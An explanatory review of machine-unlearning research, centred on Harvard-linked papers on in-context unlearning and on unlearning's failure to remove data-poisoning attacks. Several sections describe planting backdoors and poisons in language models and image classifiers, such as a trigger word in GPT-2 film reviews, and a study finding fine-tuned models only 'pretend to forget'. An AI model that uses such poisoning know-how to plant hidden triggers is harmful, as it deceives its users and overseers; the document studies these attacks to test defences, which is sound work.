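# In-Context Unlearning and the Limits of Machine Unlearning: Research from Harvard's AI4LIFE Group and Its Collaborators

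## What machine unlearning has to achieve

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model, or its behaviour, so that it acts as if certain examples had never been in its training data. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) recounts that early research responded mainly to the European right to have personal data erased. Researchers have since also looked to unlearning to deal with copyrighted text, dangerous knowledge and bad training data. For large models, unlearning is hard to do efficiently and hard to check.

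Two papers with authors at Harvard address these difficulties. *In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2024) proposed imitating deletion with only a specially written prompt. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods that change the model itself and found that none reliably removed the effects of the poisoned data.

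### A deletion request

Suppose a lender fine-tunes (further trains) a general-purpose language model on its customer records. One record, from an example by Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, is "Alice, net worth 30K, zip code 1010, score positive." Alice then asks the lender to delete her data.

The lender can erase the row from its database in a second, but that doesn't undo the row's effect on the model. During fine-tuning, the training procedure compared the model's output on Alice's row with the correct answer and slightly adjusted the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the model computes, to bring the two closer. Then it did the same for Bob and everyone else, with each adjustment starting from the weights left by the previous one. The effect of Alice's row isn't stored in any particular weight, so the lender cannot look it up and subtract it.

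Models sometimes memorise a lot about individual people in their training data. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) attached an invented patient identifier, such as ZYRA-4927, to each of a set of real clinical cases and fine-tuned models to give the diagnosis. They then withheld the case and asked for the diagnosis from the identifier alone. Apart from lucky guesses, a model can answer correctly only if it has stored which patient has which diagnosis. Across this and two other datasets, memorisation kept growing well after performance on unseen examples had peaked, for up to roughly ten times as many passes over the data. Stopping training at that peak prevented much of the memorisation, but it helped least with rare, hard-to-predict details in otherwise ordinary text, a description that fits most personal information fairly well.

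Models can memorize even details that they never have to produce. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on German hospital discharge summaries in which people's names appeared only in the input, never in the answer. They then gave the models the text leading up to a name, plus its first letter. A one-billion-parameter Llama model completed the name correctly 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after, although the number of distinct names stayed at 15. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama, correct completions fell from 83 to 48. So records do leave traces, but whether anyone can extract a given record depends on the model and the data.

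The clean solution is to remove Alice's row and retrain from the starting point on everything else. The resulting model cannot depend on her row because it was not trained on it. This may be manageable for a small fine-tuning job, but it is extremely expensive for a large model, especially if every new request requires retraining. Liu adds that just finding the material to remove can take a lot of work when the training data contain a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

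Retraining also protects Alice fully only if no copy of the old model remains. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu and Pang (2025) extracted deleted data after full retraining by using a copy of the earlier model to guide the new one. This works because the differences between the two models reflect the missing data. An organisation that has already released its weights cannot recall those copies.

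### The retrained model as the standard

The examples to remove are called the forget set, which might hold only Alice's row, or hers and nineteen others. The retrained model is one trained from scratch without the forget set. For the lender, "from scratch" means from the general-purpose model it started with. An unlearning procedure is meant to turn a model already trained on the forget set into one that can't be told apart from the retrained model.

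"Could pass for" needs some care, because training involves chance. The order of the examples is usually random, and often the initial weights are too, so the same data give a slightly different model on every run. There is no single retrained model to match, only a distribution: all the models that retraining might produce, each with its probability. Write S for the training set and F for the forget set. Let P be the distribution of models that come from training on S without F, and Q the distribution of models that come from training on all of S and then unlearning F. In the general form that Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give, the goal is

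d(Q, P) ≤ τ

where d is some measure of the distance between distributions and τ is a small tolerance. In words: over many runs, models that learned from Alice and then unlearned her should be nearly indistinguishable from models that never encountered her.

Exact unlearning means that Q and P are identical. Approximate unlearning settles for closeness. One popular way to define closeness comes from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a computation reveals about any one person. It requires, for every set A of possible models, that

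Q(A) ≤ e^ε · P(A) + δ and P(A) ≤ e^ε · Q(A) + δ.

For example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, if retraining produces a certain kind of model 10% of the time, unlearning must produce that kind between about 9% and 11% of the time.

A builder who plans for deletion can achieve exact unlearning without retraining everything from scratch. Liu describes a scheme called SISA, in which the builder splits the training data into N separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their answers. To delete Alice's data, the builder retrains only the model whose part contained her row, which takes about 1/N of the computation needed to retrain them all. Nobody has to prove that the other models forgot her data, because they were never trained on it. The drawback is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data, and much of large models' ability comes from scale.

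Approximate methods adjust the finished model. Some come with a proof that the result is close to a model retrained without the forget set, but many of these proofs cover only convex problems, in which any local minimum is also a global one. Training a neural network is not convex, and for language models practitioners mostly rely on procedures that seem to work but have no guarantee. A common one is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the loss (a measure of how wrong the model is on an example) on the forget set, whereas normal training decreases it.

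In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) proved that methods using only gradients computed on the forget set cannot always match a retrained model. Developers usually train language models in stages, and the order of the stages affects the final weights. In a simplified linear setting, Yu and colleagues applied gradient ascent to two models that had learned the same data in opposite orders. Each step multiplies part of the gap between the models by a factor greater than one, so their predictions diverge exponentially, and the models cannot both end up close to the same retrained model.

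Experiments on language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters showed the same dependence on history. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of the unlearned answers by 7.9 when the forget set was used in the first of four fine-tuning stages, but by only 0.18 when it was used in the last. This is a problem for the lender, whose customer records may well be the last data used to train the model. The result does not cover methods that also use the remaining data.

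Researchers also disagree about what counts as "machine unlearning". Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term for methods that aim to reproduce the retrained model. They class prompt-based techniques, including in-context unlearning, as external filters because the weights don't change. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju do judge their technique against models that never saw the forget set, but they compare behaviour. Whether that is enough depends on whether Alice is entitled to a model that no longer contains her record or to a system that no longer acts on it.

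### Why a high loss on the forget set proves nothing

Nobody can measure the distance between Q and P directly for a large model. Doing so would require retraining the model many times, which unlearning is meant to avoid, and even with those retrained models, comparing distributions over billions of weights is impractical. Checking the model's errors on the forget set is easier, but a badly wrong prediction for Alice's row doesn't necessarily mean the model has forgotten her.

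Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues explain why this does not follow, using an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Suppose first that the forget set is an entire class, such as all the ships. A model retrained without ships misclassifies every ship, so its loss on them should be high.

Now suppose the forget set is a random handful of ordinary pictures from all ten classes. The retrained model has still learned from thousands of similar pictures, so it should classify the deleted ones about as well as the original model did. A high loss on them is a bad sign, because it means the unlearning procedure has changed the model in a way that retraining would not have.

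Or suppose the original model already got every picture in the forget set wrong. Its loss on those pictures was high before any unlearning, and we can't predict how the retrained model would behave on them.

The same loss can therefore indicate success, damage or nothing, depending on what the retrained model would have done. Alice's row is most like the random pictures. If other customers with similar finances also had positive scores, a model that never saw Alice may well score her as positive too, and a model that predicts the opposite is treating her differently because of her record. A loss test is even less reliable for gradient ascent, which works by raising the loss on the forget set and so would pass whether or not it had removed the data's other effects on the model.

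Yoon and colleagues point out that many benchmarks for language models mistakenly treat output that no longer resembles the reference answer as evidence of forgetting. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. A model retrained without the deleted data might not, because it can sometimes infer a partly correct answer using what it learned from the remaining data.

### Membership inference

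A better test is whether anyone can still tell that the model once trained on the forget set. Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data. Training lowers the loss on the examples it uses, so in the simplest version the tester picks a threshold and labels every example with a loss at or below it a member and the rest non-members. After perfect unlearning, this method should work no better than chance on the forget set.

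Two rates measure how well such a test works. The true positive rate is the share of members that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. For random guessing, the two are equal. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, because average accuracy does not show whether a test can identify anyone with confidence.

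Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju fine-tuned a language model on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Before unlearning anything, they ran a membership test, which tries to tell whether an example was in the training data. In one setting, the true positive rate was 0.0241 at a 1% false positive rate. Given 1,000 training examples and 1,000 others, a test with these rates would correctly flag about 24 and wrongly flag 10. Its overall accuracy would be 50.7%, barely better than guessing, but 24 of the 34 examples it flagged would be training data, so the model leaks considerable information about those 24. Unlearning has to reduce the 24 correct flags to 10, the number expected from guessing at the same false positive rate.

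A drop to 10 can also mean that the test is too weak to detect what remains. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) scaled one of the strongest known attacks to models with up to a billion parameters, training the comparison models the attack needs on over 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. (AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance.) If a test can barely detect membership before unlearning, its failure afterwards is weak evidence that the data was forgotten, so the starting figure matters as much as the final one. Both Harvard papers therefore built more sensitive tests. One is LiRA-Forget, which compares unlearned models with models that never had the forget set.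 The other uses deliberately altered training examples whose traces are easier to find.

### The researchers

Himabindu Lakkaraju, who has appointments in Harvard's business school and its computer science department, leads the AI4LIFE research group and is a co-author of *In-Context Unlearning*. The group had already studied how deleting some people's data affects those whose data remains. In *Towards Bridging the Gaps*, Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023) considered a loan applicant whose bank advises them to raise their salary by 5K. Other people's deletions can change the model and make that advice invalid, so their method looks for advice that survives such changes. In *Fair Machine Unlearning*, Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2023) developed an unlearning method, with proofs, for models trained under a fairness penalty. Standard methods cannot handle these models because the penalty ties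 each person's influence to everyone else's.

Martin Pawelczyk, first author of both unlearning papers, was a postdoctoral scholar at Harvard, advised by Lakkaraju and Seth Neel. He became an assistant professor at the University of Vienna in February 2026. Neel, the only other author on both papers, ran a separate group, the SAFR AI Lab, and had joined Google Research by 2025.

The poisoning paper is a wider collaboration whose other authors are Jimmy Di, Yiwei Lu and Gautam Kamath of the University of Waterloo and Ayush Sekhari of MIT. Lakkaraju is not an author, so the paper's connection to AI4LIFE is Pawelczyk's time at Harvard, and it would be wrong to credit the paper to the group itself.

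## How in-context unlearning works and how well

In-context unlearning (ICUL) is meant for organisations that cannot change a model's weights, either because they can reach the model only through another company's interface or because they cannot afford to update billions of weights for every deletion request. It relies on in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Pawelczyk and colleagues choose those examples so that the model answers roughly as it would have if it had never been trained on a given record.

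### The prompt

The operator first copies the K examples to be forgotten into the prompt, giving each a randomly chosen wrong label. The operator then adds L other training examples with their correct labels, followed by the query, and the model predicts the next token.

Take a model fine-tuned to label film reviews, and suppose its training data included "A warm and very funny film", labelled positive. To forget that review using six correct examples (K = 1, L = 6), the whole prompt could be:

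> A warm and very funny film. negative
>
> The plot makes no sense. negative
>
> Beautifully acted from start to finish. positive
>
> I wanted to leave after ten minutes. negative
>
> A clever script with a big heart. positive
>
> Two hours of pure boredom. negative
>
> One of the best comedies of the year. positive
>
> A warm and very funny film.

The query here is the forgotten review itself, because a trace of training is most likely to show there. The operator puts the same seven labelled lines before other queries. For question answering, the operator replaces the true answer with a random one from elsewhere in the dataset.

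The model is probably a little more confident that this review is positive because it trained on it. The first line of the prompt is evidence for the opposite label, so it lowers that confidence, but on its own it tends to lower it too far. The six correct examples bring the confidence back up by showing the usual relation between wording and label. The aim is to match the confidence of a model retrained without the review. That model would almost certainly still call the review positive, so a wrong answer would usually mean that the prompt had lowered the confidence too far.

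### LiRA-Forget

To test whether unlearning brings the model's confidence to the right level, Pawelczyk and colleagues adapted LiRA, Carlini and colleagues' membership inference attack, into LiRA-Forget. LiRA distinguishes models trained on an example from models that were not. LiRA-Forget tries to distinguish models that were trained on the forget set and then unlearned it from models that were never trained on it.

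For each example x with correct label y, the tester computes a confidence score

c(x, y) = log( π / (1 − π) )

where π is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 90% gives a score of 2.2, and 99% gives 4.6. Let q be the density of this score among unlearned models and p its density among models trained without the forget set F. The test statistic is the likelihood ratio

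Λ = ∏ q(c(x, y)) / ∏ p(c(x, y))

with both products running over the examples in F. A large Λ means that the scores are more typical of a model that has unlearned F than of one that never had it.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false positive rate catches more true cases than a threshold on the likelihood ratio. Nobody can compute the densities of entire models, so LiRA-Forget computes the ratio from the densities of one number per forgotten example and cannot detect traces anywhere else. It would miss any change that Alice's row made to the scores the lender's model gives her neighbours.

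The densities come from ten shadow models, stand-ins that Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned on different random subsets of the data. Each forget set appears in the training data of five of them. The tester applies the unlearning method to those five, records the confidence scores of all ten, and fits a Gaussian (a bell curve) to each group of five. Suppose, for illustration, that the unlearned models average 3.0 on a review and the others 2.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. A new model that scores 3.0 then has Λ = e² ≈ 7.4, while a score of 2.5 gives Λ = 1, which favors neither group.

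Using the same ten models for every forget set keeps the amount of computation manageable. But five values are very few for estimating a bell curve, and poor estimates weaken the test, which makes any unlearning method look better than it is.

### What the experiments found

Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned open Bloom models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2, on samples of 25,000 examples, mostly film and product reviews and news articles to classify. They then deleted 1, 5, 10 or 20 examples at a time. They mainly compared ICUL with gradient ascent on the 1.1-billion-parameter Bloom model. ICUL had the lower true positive rate at 1% false positives in 14 of 16 cases, and its rate stayed close to chance throughout.

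But gradient ascent was a weak baseline. With 5 and 10 deletions, it left the forget set easier to detect than no unlearning did, and with 20, its accuracy on new examples dropped sharply. For small requests it kept better accuracy than ICUL, whose accuracy hardly changed with the number of deletions. The comparison also depended on tuning, since Pawelczyk and colleagues reported the best of three values of L for ICUL and the best of four learning rates for gradient ascent. An operator without shadow models could not choose L this way.

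ICUL worked somewhat better on larger models. With ten deletions on the film reviews, it cut the detection rate, compared with no unlearning, by 42% in the smallest Bloom model and by 54% in the largest. On Llama-2, detection was close to chance for 1, 10 and 20 deletions.

The results on SQuAD, the question-answering set, are less favourable:

| | Accuracy | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
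|---|---|---|
| 5 deletions, no unlearning | 72.0% | 2.41% |
| 5 deletions, ICUL | 68.7% | 1.83% |
| 10 deletions, no unlearning | 72.2% | 2.47% |
| 10 deletions, ICUL | 60.3% | 1.40% |

With ten deletions, the detectable excess over the 1% chance level fell from 1.47 percentage points to 0.40, a reduction of nearly three quarters. With five deletions, it fell by only about 40%. The larger reduction came with a drop in the model's accuracy from 72.2% to 60.3%.

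The models also leaked very little about their fine-tuning data before unlearning. They had gone through that data only once, whereas Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that memorisation keeps growing over many further passes. The experiments show that a prompt can hide a faint trace of a record, but they do not settle the harder question of whether it could hide a record that the model had memorised word for word.

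### Which parts of the prompt matter

Any set of worked examples changes a model's confidence, so ICUL might have worked for reasons unrelated to the forgotten record. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this on the film reviews, with a single deletion, by changing one part of the prompt at a time.

Detection moved further from chance when the researchers kept the correct label on the forgotten review, so the wrong label matters. Unlearning was also substantially worse than with the real ICUL prompt, at false positive rates of 1% and below, when they instead put a wrong label on a randomly chosen training example. The prompt therefore has to contain the record that someone has asked to delete.

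The number of correct examples also mattered, and four or six generally worked best. With L = 2, the test's AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.58 without unlearning, because the wrong label lowered the model's confidence so much that the forgotten review stood out more than before.

### Costs, and keeping the deleted record

On Llama-2, ICUL used 30 to 34 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 65 to 69 for gradient ascent, so it can run on cheaper hardware. But ICUL slows down queries because the model has to process the extra examples every time. A query took 0.42 seconds with one deletion, 0.99 with ten and 1.64 with twenty. Gradient ascent changes the model once, and afterwards each query takes 0.40 seconds however many records the operator has deleted. At twenty deletions, a million queries run one after another would take about two weeks longer with ICUL than with gradient ascent.

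The prompt also grows with each deletion request. Pawelczyk and colleagues say their current design makes larger requests infeasible, and twenty records is few for a lender with thousands of customers. They leave open how to use or evaluate ICUL for open-ended writing, which has no single label to flip.

ICUL also poses a privacy problem because it puts the data to be forgotten in the prompt. In the paper's example, the prompt includes Alice's row with her score changed from positive to neutral. The lender would have to keep her name, net worth and zip code and send them to the model, with the false score, whenever another customer applied. If the model belongs to another company, that company receives her data again with each query. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can sometimes reconstruct a prompt from a model's outputs, and they do not know how vulnerable ICUL is to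 this. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that storing the forgotten content may contradict the privacy goals behind unlearning.

In-context unlearning also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who obtains them, or who can query the model without the prompt, has the original model. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, lists this dependence on the prompt, including its length and composition, as the method's main trade-off.

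Pawelczyk and colleagues see ICUL as a patch to use until the operator can update the model or deploy a retrained version, and as a complement to methods that change the weights. This is reasonable when there are only a handful of requests and retraining is not far off. A patch is also easy to undo, whereas changes to the weights can have lasting side effects. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, tested six weight-changing methods and found that the models became worse at using the forgotten facts even when a user supplied them in the prompt. On one two-billion-parameter model, performance on these prompts fell by 15.5% to 100%.

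Most weight-changing methods need the deleted record as well, but only until the unlearning is done. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, point out that this can still take months, because organisations often collect requests and process them in batches. Their method, RELOAD, lets the operator erase the record immediately. At the end of training, the operator saves the gradient of the loss on the whole training set, a list of numbers giving the direction in which each weight would change the loss. Losses add up over examples, and so do their gradients:

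∇L(F) = ∇L(S) − ∇L(S without F).

The operator can compute the gradient on the remaining data and subtract it from the saved gradient, which gives the gradient on the forget set without access to the forget set itself. RELOAD uses this result to take one step of gradient ascent, resets the weights that seem most closely tied to the deleted data, and fine-tunes the model on the remaining data.

When Newatia and colleagues removed a random tenth of an image dataset, RELOAD's accuracy on the deleted images came within 0.3 percentage points of a retrained model's, compared with 18.8 for gradient ascent. On language models, RELOAD worked for small deletions but damaged general performance when the forget set was larger. It also needs access to the weights, so users of closed models, for whom ICUL was designed, cannot use it. The saved gradient takes up a lot of space, and the claim that nobody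 could reconstruct records from it is based only on the failure of known attacks, not on a proof.

### Is a wrong answer forgetting?

Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, object that producing incorrect outputs is not true forgetting. They want the model to acknowledge that it is withholding something, so they fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models to reply "forgot" when a question concerns a word the user has placed between two special markers. For example, a model asked where to find the Eiffel Tower should reply "forgot" if the marked word is "Paris", but should still answer "Paris" if the marked word is "Japan".

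The seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model replied "forgot" to 85% of the questions where it should have, and answered 80% of the others correctly. ICUL scored zero on forgetting in the same comparison, but this means very little because only the word "forgot" counted as success, and an ICUL prompt doesn't lead the model to produce it.

The disagreement is partly about the goal. If the goal is to match a retrained model, which would guess, then answering "forgot" is a failure because it reveals that there was something to delete. The objection is stronger for factual questions, where the ICUL prompt contains a false answer that the model may repeat to a user as fact.

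Takashiro and colleagues also examined their models with the logit lens, which converts the state of each intermediate layer into the word the model would produce if processing stopped there. In the Eiffel Tower example, "Paris" appeared in the middle layers and changed to "forgot" only at the last one. They concluded that the models "pretend to forget", but their summary figures support this less clearly. The score, as they define it, counts the layers at which the correct answer ranks first. Its averages range from 0 to 0.42, which would mean that in most cases the answer did not rank first at any layer. They also tested only their own fine-tuned models, so the finding does not directly describe ICUL. However, ICUL does not change the model's weights, so whatever they stored about the record remains.

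### Later tests of ICUL

Other researchers have since used ICUL as a baseline, often on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors do not exist, a model can know about them only from fine-tuning, so researchers can retrain a model without the data to be forgotten and use it for comparison. TOFU's main measure, Forget Quality, is the p-value of a statistical test for differences between the unlearned model and the retrained one. A value near 1 means the test found no evidence of a difference, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as a detectable difference.

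Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, tried to make three models forget two of the authors. ICUL's Forget Quality was 0.0005 on Llama-2 7B, 0.0286 on Phi-1.5B and 0.0143 on OPT-2.7B, so its behaviour was distinguishable from a retrained model's in all three cases. The established weight-changing methods also did badly, with none above 0.06 on Llama-2. On Phi-1.5B, ICUL overshot, which the correct examples are supposed to prevent. Its answers had a word-overlap score of 0.06 with the true ones, compared with 0.43 for the retrained model's.

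ICUL's scores on all other questions matched the original model's to four decimal places. This suggests that Deng and colleagues added the prompt only to questions about the forgotten authors, which would avoid the accuracy loss seen on SQuAD. An operator doing the same would need a reliable way to recognise those questions.

ICUL did worse as the forget set grew. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested it on the three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2:

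| Question-answer pairs to forget | ICUL's Forget Quality |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.405 |
| 200 | 0.088 |
| 400 | 0.006 |

Part of this fall may be statistical, since the same gap between two models gives a smaller p-value when more questions are compared. This cannot explain all of it, because three weight-changing methods stayed above 0.9 at every size.

Deng and colleagues also tested ICUL on BBC news articles. The model's score for reproducing the articles word for word fell from 58.4 to 10.7, well below the retrained model's 20.8. But its score for membership leakage, on which the retrained model gets 0, stayed at −99.8. Deng and colleagues warn that this score can be unreliable for news, because the articles used for comparison may come from a different period. Even so, an unchanged score would be expected if the test used the underlying model's probabilities without the prompt.

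ICUL can also keep knowledge out of the answers of much larger models. *CAP* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested it on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 with multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 88.8% to 38.6%, while its accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 84.7% to 81.5%. DeepSeek-V3's biology score fell from 83.6% to 33.2%, and its general score from 84.5% to 79.9%. *ICCU* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a newer in-context method that uses refusal rules to handle a continuing stream of deletion requests.

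These models learned the hazardous knowledge during their original training, and Wang and colleagues had no version of GPT-4.1 trained without it. They could measure how often the model still answered correctly, but not whether it behaved like a model that had never learned the material.

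## Testing unlearning with poisoned training data

LiRA-Forget misses any effect that a forgotten record has on the model's outputs for other inputs, and a tester usually doesn't know where to look for such effects. Data poisoning makes them easier to find. The tester alters a small part of the training data to produce a chosen effect in the trained model, and so knows what to measure. If the effect remains after the altered data is unlearned, the method hasn't fully removed that data's influence.

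In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues turned this idea into an audit with four steps:

1. Poison a small share of the training data.
2. Train a model on all the data and measure the poison's effect.
3. Run the unlearning method with every poisoned example in the forget set.
4. Measure the effect again.

A model retrained without the forget set has never been trained on the poison, so it remains the standard for comparison. The third step makes the audit easier to pass than a real cleanup would be, because people rarely find all the poison after an attack.

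### The poisons

The audit uses three existing kinds of attack and a new one. A targeted attack makes an image classifier mislabel one particular picture while classifying the rest normally. That picture isn't in the training data, so a test limited to the forget set would not include it. A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger, in this case the word "Disney" in a film review. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall accuracy.

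The new attack does no noticeable harm. The tester adds random noise to some training examples, keeps a copy of the noise, and later checks whether the model still depends on it.

### The Gaussian Unlearning Score

A CIFAR-10 picture is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. The tester draws noise ξ, a list of 3,072 independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance ε², adds it to the clean picture x, and trains the model on x + ξ. For text, the tester adds the noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model.

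After training, the tester computes the input gradient g, which gives the rate at which the loss on the clean picture would change if each of its numbers changed slightly. The test statistic for that picture is

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖)

where ⟨g, ξ⟩ is the inner product (multiply matching entries and add up the results) and ‖g‖ is the length of g.

If the model never trained on ξ, then g does not depend on ξ, and the inner product is a sum of independent Gaussian terms with mean 0 and total variance ε²‖g‖². Dividing by ε‖g‖ makes the variance 1, so I follows a standard normal distribution for any model and picture.

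If the model trained on ξ, the noise affected its weights. The gradient depends on the weights, so it also depends on ξ, and the average value of I moves away from 0. The Gaussian Unlearning Score is the average of I over all the poisoned examples.

In one experiment, Pawelczyk and colleagues planted noise in 750 pictures and then tried to unlearn them with noisy gradient descent, which continues training on the remaining data and adds fresh randomness to each update. The fitted mean shift was 0.346 before unlearning and 0.234 after. To convert a shift into a detection rate, set the threshold at 2.326, which wrongly flags 1% of fresh noise. For a mean shift of size μ, the true positive rate is

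1 − Φ(2.326 − μ)

where Φ(t) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below t. This gives about 2.4% before unlearning and 1.8% after. Perfect unlearning would give 1%.

A rate of 1.8% means that the test can rarely identify an individual picture, but the tester can be almost certain that the method left traces of the 750 pictures as a group. If the model did not depend on the noise, the average of 750 values of I would have a standard error of about 0.037, so a shift of 0.234 is more than six standard errors from zero.

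Computing the score takes only one training run, whereas LiRA-Forget requires a set of shadow models. But the tester has to add the noise before training. The lender can therefore use the score to measure how well a method works in a trial, but not to check whether a finished model has forgotten Alice's unaltered row.

### What eight unlearning methods achieved

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested unlearning methods on ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and on a 355-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned on 25,000 IMDb film reviews. Each method could use up to 10% of the computation spent on the original training or fine-tuning.

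Four of the eight methods use only the remaining data. Gradient descent and noisy gradient descent continue training the model on it. CFk does the same but changes only the last few layers, and EUk retrains those layers from scratch. The other four methods, including gradient ascent, use the forget set. NegGrad+ combines ascent on the forget set with descent on the remaining data. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on the remaining data and diverge from them on the forget set. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the other data.

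No method removed every kind of poison. The indiscriminate attack gave the widest range of results. With 2.5% of the training pictures poisoned, accuracy on new pictures was:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, no unlearning | 69.62% |
| Gradient descent | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 84.15% |
| CFk | 63.80% |
| EUk | 43.26% |
| Noisy gradient descent, NegGrad+, gradient ascent | 10% |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.24% |

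Gradient descent recovered about 87% of the lost accuracy. SCRUB recovered about 74%, although the paper's text describes it as failing completely against this attack. CFk and EUk made the model worse, perhaps because the earlier layers, which they do not change, were still damaged. Guessing among ten classes would give an accuracy of 10%.

The planted noise produced a different ranking. With noise in 1.5% of the pictures, the true positive rate at 1% false positives was 2.8% before unlearning. Gradient descent left it at 2.8%, CFk at 2.7% and EUk at 2.6%. Noisy gradient descent did best, with a rate of 1.5%, and its accuracy on new pictures was 87.3%, compared with 89.9% for the retrained model. Gradient ascent reached 1.8%, but its accuracy fell to 62.1%. (Gradient ascent has since come in for separate criticism in *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025).)

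Continuing to train on clean data repaired most of the damage from one poison but had no effect on the other. Test accuracy is the only measure of success against the indiscriminate attack, and a model can regain it while retaining traces of the poisoned pictures. The noise test can detect traces that don't visibly affect accuracy.

Gradient ascent had some success against the targeted attack on ResNet-18, but it again lowered accuracy by well over ten percentage points. None of the methods tested on the GPT-2 backdoor removed it. EUk reduced GPT-2's accuracy to zero, probably because retraining the last layers from scratch destroyed the model's ability to produce text.

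Most of the methods nevertheless passed the simplest membership test, a loss threshold, so an auditor relying on it would have concluded that they worked. But at low false positive rates, the test performed no better than chance even before unlearning, so it could not show whether unlearning had removed the data's influence. This is a good reason to distrust the loss test, but it doesn't show that the planted noise is a better test than LiRA-Forget, because Pawelczyk and colleagues did not compare the two.

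The researchers also did not test in-context unlearning. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged, so its Gaussian Unlearning Score could change only with the prompt in place, since the prompt could alter the input gradient.

### How far the results reach

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than that from the image classifier. With noise in 1.5% of the reviews, the test detected 11.9% of the planted noise at a 10% false positive rate, so there was little for any method to remove. After unlearning, the detection rates for four methods ranged from 11.7% to 12.1%, too close to rank them. The signal was clearer with 2.5% of the reviews poisoned. In that test, noisy gradient descent cut detection from 14.3% to 11.0%, but the resulting model's accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 88.5% for a retrained model.

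The targeted attack failed on 71.2% of the pictures that Pawelczyk and colleagues tried it on. The targeted results cover only the pictures on which the attack worked, because unlearning can't be tested where the attack had no effect to remove. For the indiscriminate attack, the researchers put no limit on how much they altered each poisoned picture, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic. Both models are also very small by current standards. An unlearning method that fails on them may still work on a large model, though these experiments give no reason to expect it.

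These weaknesses matter less for the paper's main claim than they would for a claim that some method works. A general-purpose unlearning method should pass all of these tests, so one clear failure is enough to show that a method isn't general-purpose. Even without the GPT-2 results, the image results include such failures.

### Two possible explanations

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose that poisoned examples change a model's weights more than ordinary data does, so undoing their effect takes more updates than a small computing budget allows. They tested this by training logistic regression, a simple classifier with a single best solution, on features taken from a ResNet-18. Removing 384 poisoned examples and retraining changed the weights much more than removing 384 random clean examples did.

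They also propose that the poison pushes the weights at right angles to the directions that reduce the loss on clean data. Continued training on clean data moves the weights only in those directions, so it would do almost nothing to push them back.

To test this, they used linear regression on 10,000 synthetic examples, each with 1,000 features, of which only the first 50 carried useful information. They compared the updates from clean data with the change needed to reach the retrained model. For indiscriminate poison, the two were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity close to zero. As a control, they unlearned clean examples, and needed 3,200 to shift the model as much as 1,000 poisoned ones did.

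Neither explanation fully accounts for the results on the larger models. The experiment on direction used indiscriminate poison, but gradient descent on clean data largely repaired the damage from that poison in ResNet-18. If direction were the only problem, methods that also use the poisoned examples should have done better, but gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced the same classifier to chance accuracy. Both explanations are plausible for simple models with one best solution, but nobody has yet shown that they hold for deep networks.

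### When some of the poison is missing

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studies a harder version of the problem, in which a developer discovers that someone has manipulated part of the training data but can identify only some of the affected examples. Corrective unlearning means removing the harm done by all the affected examples, including the unidentified ones.

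Retraining without the forget set no longer works as the standard for unlearning, because the undiscovered poison is still in the remaining data and the new model learns the same behaviour from it. Goel and colleagues planted a simple backdoor, a small patch of white pixels, in 1% of the training images. Retraining did not help at all until they had identified at least 80% of the poisoned images.

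SSD did much better. It removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned data identified, though accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about nine percentage points. It failed completely when the manipulation swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs.

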